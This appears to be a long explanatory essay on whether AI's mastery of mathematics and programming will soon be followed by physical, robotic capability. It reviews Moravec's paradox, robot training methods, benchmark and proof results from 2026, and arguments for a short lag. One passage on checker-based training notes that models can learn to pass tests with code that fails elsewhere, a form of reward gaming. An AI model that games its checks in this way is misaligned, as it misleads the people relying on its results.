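# Will machines master the physical world soon after they master logic?

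## The forecast and the terms it depends on

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) has produced software that proves theorems, writes programs and plays board games by working on symbols, and robots that see, move and handle objects. The software has advanced much further than the robots, and many forecasters expect this order to continue, with AI surpassing people first in tasks with explicit rules, such as mathematics and programming, and a short time later in physical work. The length of that delay matters because farms, building sites, hospitals and kitchens depend on manual work. A delay of thirty years would leave most of this work to people for a generation after machines had surpassed mathematicians, while a delay of two years would give workers hardly any time to retrain.

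The forecast combines two claims. The first is that machines will surpass people in most logical tasks, meaning tasks that have explicit rules and results anyone can check without bodily action or feeling, such as a proof, a program or a game of chess. The second is that physical capability, meaning the ability to perceive, move and handle things in the real world well enough to do useful work, will follow quickly. The lag is the time between machines surpassing people in most logical tasks and surpassing them in most physical tasks. A person can accept the first claim, which recent AI systems have gone a long way towards settling, and still think the lag will last decades. But "surpass", "physical capability" and "quickly" need precise definitions before anyone can argue about the length of the lag.

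### What the words can mean

The meaning of "surpass" depends on which person the machine is compared with. In *The Universal Robot*, Hans Moravec (1991) described two desk-sized computers from Carnegie Mellon University that played chess at the level of the world's top hundred players. Such a machine easily beats a typical person, but no machine beat the world champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. The choice of person changes the forecast date a lot in mathematics, where most adults can't follow what the best people do. It matters less for a chore like loading a dishwasher, which nearly every adult does well after a lifetime of handling things. The gap between people is wide again in surgery and stonemasonry. The comparison should also include speed and cost, because a robot that takes three hours to load a dishwasher has not surpassed people, even if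 it loads it flawlessly.

"Physical capability" is looser still. It has at least four readings, and the dishwasher shows how far apart they are.

The weakest reading of "master the physical world" is one successful demonstration. A robot loads a dishwasher once, on film, in a kitchen and with plates that its makers chose, perhaps after several failed takes. This shows that the hardware can make the movements. But Moravec, looking back over twenty-five years of robotics, wrote that each fashionable approach "produces some simple showcase demonstrations, then bogs down on real problems". A film can also leave out that a person was steering the robot remotely, which is called teleoperation. If a teleoperated robot fills a dishwasher, that is evidence about its motors and grippers but not about its software.

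Reliable repetition means loading the same dishwasher with the same crockery every evening. If a load holds thirty items, and the robot places each one correctly 99 times in 100 with independent errors, it completes a whole load without a mistake about 74 per cent of the time. Roughly one evening in four, something breaks, jams or goes in upside down. At 999 times in 1,000, the figure rises to 97 per cent, or about one failed load a month, but a short film would not show the difference between the two robots.

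Roboticists use "generalisation" to mean success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. For example, a robot might enter a kitchen it has no data on, find the dishwasher, work out how the racks slide and load whatever is in the sink. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, the economist Richard Langlois (2002) distinguishes parametric variation, which stays within a known list of possibilities, from structural variation, which does not. Machines cope fairly easily with parametric variation, such as twelve types of plate in any order. Real kitchens also present plenty of structural problems, such as a wooden board that shouldn't go in the dishwasher, a cracked glass, or a toddler who has climbed onto the open door.

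Finally, use at scale means that robots load a large share of the world's dishwashers. This depends on skill, price, repairs, safety rules and how many robots factories can make. It also depends on what else the robots could be doing. Langlois takes this point from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who argued in 1960 that what machines can do "says nothing of how we shall use them". In Simon's example, if computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but only a hundred times faster than stenographers, a firm employs fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. So people might keep loading dishwashers for some time after robots become better at it.

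Robots do not have to reach these four in order. Moravec noted that the best robots of 1991 cost as much as a house and had found profitable work in only a few niches, such as spray painting and spot welding cars. Those robots repeated their tasks reliably and had paying customers, but they could barely cope with an unfamiliar place. They could work in a car factory because the factory brought every car body to the same spot. Simon had also described this choice between making a machine flexible enough for its surroundings and simplifying the surroundings until a rigid machine will do. Langlois gives the example of rough ground, which explorers crossed on legs and railway companies flattened so they could lay track.

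The dishwasher is a case of simplified surroundings. Its designers built a closed box in which jets of water clean the dishes, rather than a machine that scrubs plates at a sink, but somebody must first put the dishes in the right places. Langlois calls people in that position "buffers", because they stand between a messy world and a machine that needs tidy inputs. Loading is hard to automate partly because it is what remained after engineers had automated the easy part. Simplified surroundings also make the forecast harder to judge, because a company could eliminate the chore by selling standard crockery and a cupboard that washed it in place, without any machine having matched a human hand. That would count as use at scale in an economist's sense, but it would be weak evidence that machines had mastered the physical world.

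Most people probably use "mastery" to mean something like doing most physical tasks reliably in unfamiliar places, at a speed and cost comparable to a person's. A demonstration is too weak a test of this, and use at scale depends partly on things like factory capacity, which matter a great deal for people's jobs but have nothing to do with how capable a robot is.

"Quickly" could mean two years or fifteen, and much of the difference depends on how the other two words are defined. In a hypothetical timeline, machines pass the typical person in most logical tasks in year 0 and the best experts in year 4. A robot first loads a dishwasher on film in year 2, does it reliably in one kitchen in year 6 and in unfamiliar kitchens in year 9, and is common in households in year 15. In this same timeline, the lag is fifteen years if counted from passing the typical person to common household use, but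 five if counted from passing the best experts to reliability in unfamiliar kitchens. Counted from passing the best experts to the first film, it is minus two years, because the physical milestone came first. The dishwasher is also only one task, and a robot that can load one may be unable to fold a shirt.

### Where the expected order comes from

The idea that machines would match human thinking before human sight and dexterity dates back at least to Simon's 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" Simon listed three things people still did better than machines: solving problems flexibly, using their senses and hands flexibly, and walking to wherever they were needed, over rough ground as well as smooth. In the passages that Langlois quotes, Simon wrote that it would be surprising if machines did not duplicate the brain's problem-solving within a decade, and added,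 "We are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs."

Simon did not expect a long lag. In the same essay, he predicted that machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organisations in "much less than twenty-five years". If the brain took the full decade, the eyes, hands and legs would follow less than fifteen years later. Simon was therefore an early holder of the short-lag forecast, if a lag of that length counts as short. In 2002, Langlois judged that machines were still far from human perception and movement. He thought that whether they had duplicated human problem-solving depended on what one counts as duplicating, the same problem of definition that arises with "surpass".

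By then there was some experience with robotics, which Moravec describes in his 1991 essay. By 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers, about as well and as fast as college freshmen. In the early 1970s groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. Their best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, often failed altogether, and did much worse than a six-month-old child. Twenty years later the gap was still there. The Carnegie Mellon chess computers played like grandmasters as long as someone typed in the moves, but the best machine for finding and moving the pieces was complicated and unreliable.

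The best-known statement of this pattern, called Moravec's paradox, is in Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility.

His explanation is evolutionary. Animals have had to see and move to stay alive for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has organised large parts of the brain to do both very efficiently. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old. The parts of the brain that do it are poorly organised for it, and people are not very good at it in absolute terms. They failed to notice because until recently they had nothing to compare themselves with. It is therefore much easier to build a machine that outperforms people at logic than one that outperforms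 them at picking up blocks.

Moravec compared the circuits in the retina that detect edges and motion with computer programs that do the same job, and estimated that matching one retina takes a billion computations per second. Scaling this up to a whole brain gave him ten trillion operations per second. By his reckoning, the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in a few narrow areas such as chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable in perception, movement and common sense. He also estimated that machines' calculating power grows a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, closing a millionfold gap takes forty years, which implies that machines would match people at kitchen work about forty years after matching them at chess.

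This arithmetic deserves less trust than the observation behind it. It extends a figure for one small patch of nerve tissue to the entire brain, and it treats skill as mainly a matter of computing power. Ordinary graphics cards passed ten trillion operations per second years ago, but that alone made no robot dexterous. The evolutionary argument is stronger, but it explains only why machines would master logic before physical skill, not how long the gap would be. It also assumes that engineers have to repeat evolution's work. If a machine can copy a finished skill from recordings of people using it, how long ago the skill evolved may matter much less.

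Ege Erdil's more cautious version, in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), is that a task's difficulty for people correlates at best weakly with its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not pick out each cat in a photograph as well as people do until the 2010s. If difficulty is reversed, AI will master physical work last, but if human difficulty is only a poor guide, AI may master some physical tasks early and some logical ones late. Arvind Narayanan, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, disputes that the paradox has any predictive power.

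Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT, gave his own version in *The Society of Mind* (1986), where he wrote that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". People notice themselves struggling with algebra and can recite the steps, but they keep hold of a wet glass without noticing how they do it and cannot explain it.

### How robots are controlled and trained

That inability makes robots hard to program, because there is no list of steps to copy. A robot senses its surroundings through cameras and the position of its own body through sensors that measure the angle of each joint. Some robot hands also have force or touch sensors. Many times a second, a computer reads all these sensors and sends commands to the motors. The program that turns the readings into movements is called the robot policy. For a welding robot, it can be little more than a list of positions that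 an engineer typed in. A fixed list doesn't work for washing dishes, because the plates are piled differently each time. The policy for this kind of work is now usually a neural network, which is a program with a very large number of adjustable values that training sets gradually.

One way to train the network is to show it examples. A person teleoperates the robot through the whole job, often by moving a second pair of arms that the robot's arms copy. A computer records the camera and joint-sensor readings at each instant, along with the movement the person chose. Training on many such recordings adjusts the network until it outputs roughly what the person would have done. Teleoperation avoids Minsky's problem because the operator doesn't have to explain anything. The method's best-known weakness is drift. For example, the robot might grip a bowl a centimetre too far to the left. The operator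 never did this, so the recordings don't show how to recover. The robot's next movement is a little worse, and eventually it drops the bowl. Operators can record recoveries too, but each recording takes up both a person's and a robot's time.

In learning by trial, by contrast, the robot tries movements, and the training program scores them and makes the successful ones more likely. Moravec sketched this in 1991 with a kitchen robot that keeps banging its elbow while chopping beef. A "pain" signal lowers the weight of whatever choice led to the collision, and over time the robot switches to its other hand. Moravec expected this kind of teaching to be very tedious, so he proposed that a later robot should rehearse in simulation, with each imaginary collision adjusting the weights as a real one would. Robotics laboratories now do this routinely, with thousands of simulated robots practising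 at once. Moravec also foresaw that a simulator would be difficult to build because it has to contain a great deal that no camera can see, such as how much force it takes to turn a tap. A robot that has practised with slightly wrong friction may fail in the real world, so engineers try to guard against this by varying friction, weight and lighting at random during practice. The method has done well for walking. Manipulation, which is grasping, moving and changing objects with a hand or gripper, is harder to simulate because so much depends on the exact contact between fingers and things that are wet, soft or stacked.

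A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a newer kind of robot policy that takes camera images and an instruction in words, such as "put the glasses on the top rack", and outputs movements. Developers commonly start with a general AI model, which is a large model trained mainly on text, images and code, without robots in mind. They choose one that handles images and text, then train it further on teleoperated recordings. The starting model already links the word "glass" to the look of thousands of glasses, but the recordings still have to teach the movement, because a captioned photograph of a wineglass contains no information about how hard to squeeze the stem.

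Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are one reason people today expect a shorter lag than history suggests. The theorem provers of 1965 had nothing a robot arm could use, so better logic did not bring better robots. A VLA shares much of its training with the models that write programs and proofs, so progress on those models can carry over to the robot, at least for recognising objects and following instructions. It is much less clear how far it carries over to the robot's movements.

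## How far machines surpass people in logical tasks

A computer can often check whether an answer is right or a program works without human help. Developers now train AI using these checks, which is a large part of why it has improved much faster in mathematics and programming than in most other work. AI's results as of December 2026 settle much of the forecast's first claim, more so for mathematics than for programming.

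### Training on answers that a program can check

A general AI model first learns to predict text, which lets it write plausible solutions that are often wrong. Developers then train it by trial and error, much as roboticists train robots in simulation. The training software gives the model a problem, and the model writes many attempts, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. A separate program checks each attempt, either by comparing a numerical answer with the known one or by running code on a set of tests. The training software then adjusts the model's internal values so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely.

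Suppose the model makes 64 attempts at a problem and gets 4 right. In one common version of the method, a right attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the software subtracts the average, here 0.0625, from each score. Each right attempt then counts for +0.9375 and each wrong one for −0.0625, so the 4 successes together carry as much weight as the 60 failures. If all 64 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model sometimes solves, and harder ones as it improves.

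Machines don't need a person to show them how to solve a logical problem, the way a teleoperator shows a robot how to do a physical task. A computer can also run thousands of attempts at once, a failed proof breaks nothing, and every attempt starts from exactly the same problem.

The model learns whatever the checker rewards, so it can reach the right number by bad reasoning, or write a program that passes the tests but fails on everything else. Proofs are harder to check because there is no single answer to compare them with. Mathematicians get around this by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language that breaks an argument into steps basic enough for a computer to verify. Translating an ordinary proof into Lean used to be slow work for experts.

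Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics, describes how quickly AI improved in 2026 at translating mathematics into Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. In May, Meta published Lean versions of 26 textbooks, which were full of errors. In early September, a group of AI agents (models that work through many steps on their own) at the AI company Anthropic translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The result was about 13 million lines long, and experts accepted it. By 9 November, Anthropic's researchers said they could do the same job in 30 hours. A model that can translate its own proofs can check its own work, which makes much more of mathematics usable for training.

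It is uncertain how much of the progress comes from automatic checking alone. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school students. It worked without tools, under the contestants' time limits, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Former medallists graded them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), OpenAI's researchers credited general-purpose reinforcement learning, the scored-attempts method, with very little work specific to the Olympiad, but did not share the technical details.

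The same training system produced a model that narrowly lost to a human in a programming contest that month. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that its models had solved all twelve problems from the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where the best human team solved eleven.

### Scores on harder tests

FrontierMath is a collection of problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Each has a definite answer that a program can check, and the hardest problems, Tier 4, are research-level. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported 97.6 per cent for the new model, compared with 87.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

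The 2025 and 2026 figures come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch published an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and the corrected version has 43 problems in Tier 4. A faulty answer key marks right answers wrong, so part of the rise may be due to the corrections. They can't account for most of it, because even if 42 per cent of Tier 4 problems had been faulty and the best 2025 model had solved every one of those, its score would have been below 50 per cent. Epoch now considers the tier saturated, meaning it is too easy to measure further progress.

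The ARC Prize Foundation's test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, no model scored as much as 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra, each with different software connecting the model to the game. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up, where the only memory it keeps is the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own system for managing context, where it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

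The gap was widest when the testers set the model to reason only briefly. It scored 17.5 per cent on the standard set-up, but worked out nearly all the games, scoring 98.0 per cent, once it kept its earlier reasoning. Much of the shortfall on the standard set-up therefore seems to be a problem of memory. The standard figure is still fairer for comparing companies, because every model gets the same set-up.

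ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public who were not selected for puzzle skill. Its baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people who finished. With OpenAI's memory features on, Astra needed fewer actions than this on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected people to stay ahead of machines on this measure, because it thought a model might solve a game but need far more exploration than a person. The comparison is with typical people, so it does not show how Astra would do against expert players.

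Programming scores are much further below the maximum. In OpenAI's own tables, Astra scored 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands, and 53.3 per cent on the main part of the coding test FrontierCode, where the older Claude Fable 5 did slightly better. It completed 63.9 per cent of OpenAI's internal database migration tasks. Scores aren't always high even when results can be clearly checked. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, which tests the same skill.

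OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, on 17 November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it scored nine percentage points higher than its predecessor on a test of scientific work at the command line and 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments with several steps, both at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also claimed a lead of 5.5 points over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, but that comparison is a little uneven because Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The gains over GPT-6 Astra are useful but much smaller than the jump on FrontierMath.

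### The proofs of autumn 2026

The people who write a test already know the answers. Open problems make a harder comparison because no person has solved them. Since September, OpenAI and Anthropic have claimed to solve a great many of these problems.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. People had also been close to solving the problem themselves. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a disputed loophole, so it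 may not answer the question the institute meant to ask.

Four weeks later OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took about three hours of the computing that its ChatGPT Pro service spends on reasoning. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9 per cent of these problems, which mathematicians had left unsolved.

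Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew the three because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript. OpenAI also revised fourteen more. Hardly anyone had had time to read the rest, so three withdrawals out of 722 reveal little about the true error rate. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, considered seven of them relevant, and found that only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

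Estimates of how much OpenAI had verified before publication vary. Quanta Magazine reports that about a third of the results came with formal proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that about half were published without full verification. How the model found the results is also in doubt. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not release the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. This second doubt is about how much help the model had, and it does not weaken a proof that passes Lean.

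Lean, however, confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the code. Somebody still has to confirm that this is the statement mathematicians cared about. On the Navier–Stokes problem, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

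A smaller mismatch appeared in a result that OpenAI announced on 26 October, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Some methods are faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments, but under the hypothesis every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI said its model had found an algorithm that beats this bound for every such *c*. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean proof confirms a slightly slower algorithm than the paper describes, but still one fast enough to refute the hypothesis.

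Two of the researchers who formulated the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, are organising an independent review of OpenAI's claimed disproof with Ryan Williams of MIT. They asked people not to take their involvement as certification, Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports. Anthropic has also announced a disproof, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*. This makes it less likely that the result rests on one company's mistake.

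The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is more serious. OpenAI claimed a proof that the theory exists in the strict mathematical sense, which is only half of another million-dollar problem. On 10 November five outside physicists accepted the proof after checking that the Lean code corresponded to the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem statement excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless further properties come with it. If he's right, the advertised result can be misleading even if the code has no errors.

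The largest claim came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. He released 17 million lines of Lean code but no version that a person could read. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that the code passed several independent checks. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that by early December other people had cut the code to 300,000 lines, and in one case to 76,000, and a few leading mathematicians were beginning to follow the argument.

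The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that in October Terence Tao, one of the most respected living mathematicians, did not expect a solution before 2050. It also reports his later comment that people had learned almost nothing mathematically from what Alpöge and Claude did.

Many mathematicians share that complaint. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the October release, which included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The proof has a Lean certificate, but Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards that proof for many years, found the text nearly unreadable. Almost no one had understood any of the other proofs either.

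This matters less for the forecast than for mathematics, because a correct proof of the right statement completes a logical task even if nobody enjoys reading it. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, thinks AI went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher within a single year, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. Allowing for the loopholes and the withdrawn papers, his assessment looks about right for problems that somebody has already stated precisely.

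### Where the results are weaker

AI companies choose which successes to announce, so runs with a known number of attempts are more informative. In one such run, with a fixed budget, Epoch had AI attempt 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved 2. This result is a useful correction to the headlines, but people hadn't solved those problems either, so showing that machines fall short of people would take a test on tasks that people can do.

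Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Getting the code to work was evidently not the obstacle. The test covered only two papers, and the developers of both models have since released stronger ones. Still, the result fits the account of training given above. Developers can't simply reward a model for writing good research papers, because no program can mark a paper as right or wrong.

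Tests of programming have problems too. In SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test, models try to fix real faults in public software, and automatic tests check each fix. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of its problems, the 27.6 per cent of the set that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of these had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Unfair tests lower scores and leaked problems raise them, so nobody can tell whether the scores were too high or too low. Tests that reject correct code do more harm in training than in evaluation, because they teach the model to avoid writing such code.

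METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of software tasks and then has models try them. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50 per cent chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR now considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the horizons of the newest models are very uncertain.

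A 50 per cent success rate is a low standard, and the horizon is much shorter under a higher one. In November 2025 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes for 80 per cent. If a model had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its chance of finishing a task of *t* minutes would be e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the rate of such mistakes. Its 80 per cent horizon would then be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon, or roughly an hour and a half here. METR's estimate is much lower, which suggests that the model's failures depend on more than task length, and that it fails some quite short tasks while completing some long ones.

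Even by the generous formula, a model with a 12-hour horizon can handle only tasks of about ten minutes at 99 per cent success. That is reliable enough for programmers when tests catch the mistakes and the model can try again, but not for a company that wants to hand over a week's work without reading it.

### What "most logical tasks" can now mean

The claim that machines surpass people in logical tasks is close to settled if it means most kinds of task with explicit rules and a checkable result. Machines beat everyone at board games, do better than nearly everyone in mathematics contests, and have proved statements that specialists had failed to prove for decades. But nobody has shown that machines surpass people in most of the work that mathematicians and programmers do. Much of that work is deciding which questions are worth asking or finding out what a customer wants, and these fall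 outside the definition of a logical task because no rule decides whether the result is right.

Only some programming fits the definition of a logical task. Writing a function that has a complete set of tests fits it as well as writing a proof does, but writing a large program for a hospital does not, because the users may reject the program even if it passes every test.

ARC Prize is similarly cautious about its own test. The foundation defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it does not claim that Astra qualifies. One of its reasons is that the games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A player who has seen a rule work once can usually rely on it. Astra took advantage of this by inventing a compact notation for each game, which recorded the position of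 every object and the exact order of moves, and using it to plan. The goals are also closed-ended, which means that every level has a finish that the software detects.

In a kitchen, by contrast, a wet plate slips a little differently each time, and nobody has written down exactly what counts as clean. The same models can control a robot, but their ARC-AGI-3 scores are poor evidence of how well they would do so in a kitchen.

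Physics already shows some of this difference. It uses plenty of mathematics, but experiments decide between equally consistent theories. An article in Defector suggests that AI's advantage shrinks as a field relies less on deduction and more on experiment. Its example is an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. This is weak support, since it is one failure on a problem that no physicist has solved either. The general point is more convincing because every experiment takes time and materials, and training on proofs avoids both.

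The results so far give rough dates for the start of the lag between mastering logic and mastering the physical world. Machines had passed the typical adult in contest mathematics by summer 2025 at the latest, and they matched the best mathematicians on precisely stated problems in about autumn 2026. In software, they have passed the best contestants but, on the evidence so far, not the best engineers working on large projects. If the lag is counted from when machines matched the best mathematicians, it had lasted only a few months by December 2026, so even a forecast of two years could still be right.

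## The case that physical capability will follow within a few years

Forecasters who expect a short lag think AI is becoming general enough for its progress in logical tasks to carry over to robots. An AI that could do most mental work might control robots as a human operator does. It might also do the research that leads to better robots. It would make mental work cheap, leaving physical labour as the main limit on production and giving investors a strong reason to automate it.

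### Steering a robot as a person would

A person can usually steer an unfamiliar teleoperated robot fairly well within hours, without anyone first collecting thousands of recordings. In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable AI to learn the same way, by trying the controls and quickly getting better. Robotics would then need little specialized software, because one AI design could work out how to use any body that engineers connected to it. Byrnes thinks robotics would still need some hardware research, but not much, since teleoperated robots are already quite capable and cheap despite very low demand.

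A commenter under Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* makes the same argument more bluntly. Many forecasters expect an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. The commenter writes that if the resulting AI couldn't control an arbitrary robot much better than people can, it wasn't a true intelligence explosion. This argument holds partly by definition, because it treats physical skill as part of being highly intelligent, and it leaves open when such an AI will exist.

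The claim about hardware has better support. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, a 2026 essay, describes a Wall Street Journal test in which an operator wearing a headset controlled 1X's humanoid robot, NEO, as it loaded a dishwasher and folded laundry. Robots like this are slow and clumsy, but their bodies can already do such chores. They have few buyers partly because each one needs a human operator, so the owner saves no labour. An AI pilot would remove the need for that operator.

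The "few hours" are misleading, though. An adult operator has spent decades learning how plates slide, how cloth folds and how hard to squeeze a glass, and needs the hours only to apply this knowledge through new arms. A model that proves theorems may have no such knowledge to apply. Binder answers that an AI able to do every remote job (any job a person can do through a computer) would need this physical knowledge anyway, since jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation involve predicting how things move. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* predicts that such an AI would roughly follow the human pattern, becoming passable at a new machine within hours and proficient within months. Developers could then copy what it had learned to every other robot of that type, which they can't do with a crane driver's skill.

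In this answer, the lag starts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, not with the proofs of autumn 2026. By AGI, Binder means roughly an AI that can do every remote job, and in August 2026 he judged that current systems were not close to it. Byrnes doubts that today's kind of model will ever get there, and guesses that a different kind will in 5 to 25 years. If AGI arrived in 2032 and capable robots four years later, the robots would be four years behind AGI but ten years behind the machines that matched the best mathematicians. The piloting argument therefore supports a short lag between logical and physical mastery only if general ability follows soon after logical ability.

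In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), Phillip Isola, who works on AI at MIT, makes a case that doesn't depend on AGI. He thinks existing models such as Fable and Astra could soon be quite competent at using robots in general. Engineers now customise a separate policy for each type of robot, which is slow. A general AI model runs in a data centre and could command any robot with an internet connection once a software update gave it access to the controls, without new sensors or motors. Physical skill could then spread about as fast as other software does. But Isola notes that these models still control robots far less well than purpose-built systems do and take a long time between commands. His argument is therefore more about how quickly a skill would spread than about how soon the models will have it.

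### Research by machines

If AI pilots turn out clumsy, automated researchers might find out why and fix it. They could design better training methods, write more accurate simulators and propose new motors or grippers. There could also be a great many of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that human research effort grows about 4 per cent a year. In early 2025, the cost of running a model of fixed ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models was growing 2.5-fold. If those trends lasted until AI research effort matched human research effort, AI research effort would then grow at least 25-fold a year (10 × 2.5).

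MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect more progress in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, than in fields where experiments are slow or expensive. Robotics includes both kinds of work. An AI might write a new training method in an afternoon, but somebody still has to test whether the robot performs better with it.

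Inference Magazine replies that a computer can test whether a change to an AI that does research has made it better, but testing a robot takes real objects, time and money. The problem is worse for hardware. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds attempts to make artificial skin, including a material that conducts electricity in proportion to the force on it. AI could suggest where to put the sensors to keep the wiring simple, but it can't reliably predict from a simulation how the skin will hold up after a month of intense use. The models that predict how new materials behave also depend on laboratory measurements. Inference Magazine thinks that very good AI would reduce the number of prototypes, but that people would still have to build and test some.

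### The limit set by physical testing

Suppose physical testing takes a share *p* of the time in each development cycle, thinking takes the rest, and AI makes the thinking *s* times as fast. The whole cycle then runs 1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*s*) times as fast. As *s* grows, this speedup approaches 1/*p*.

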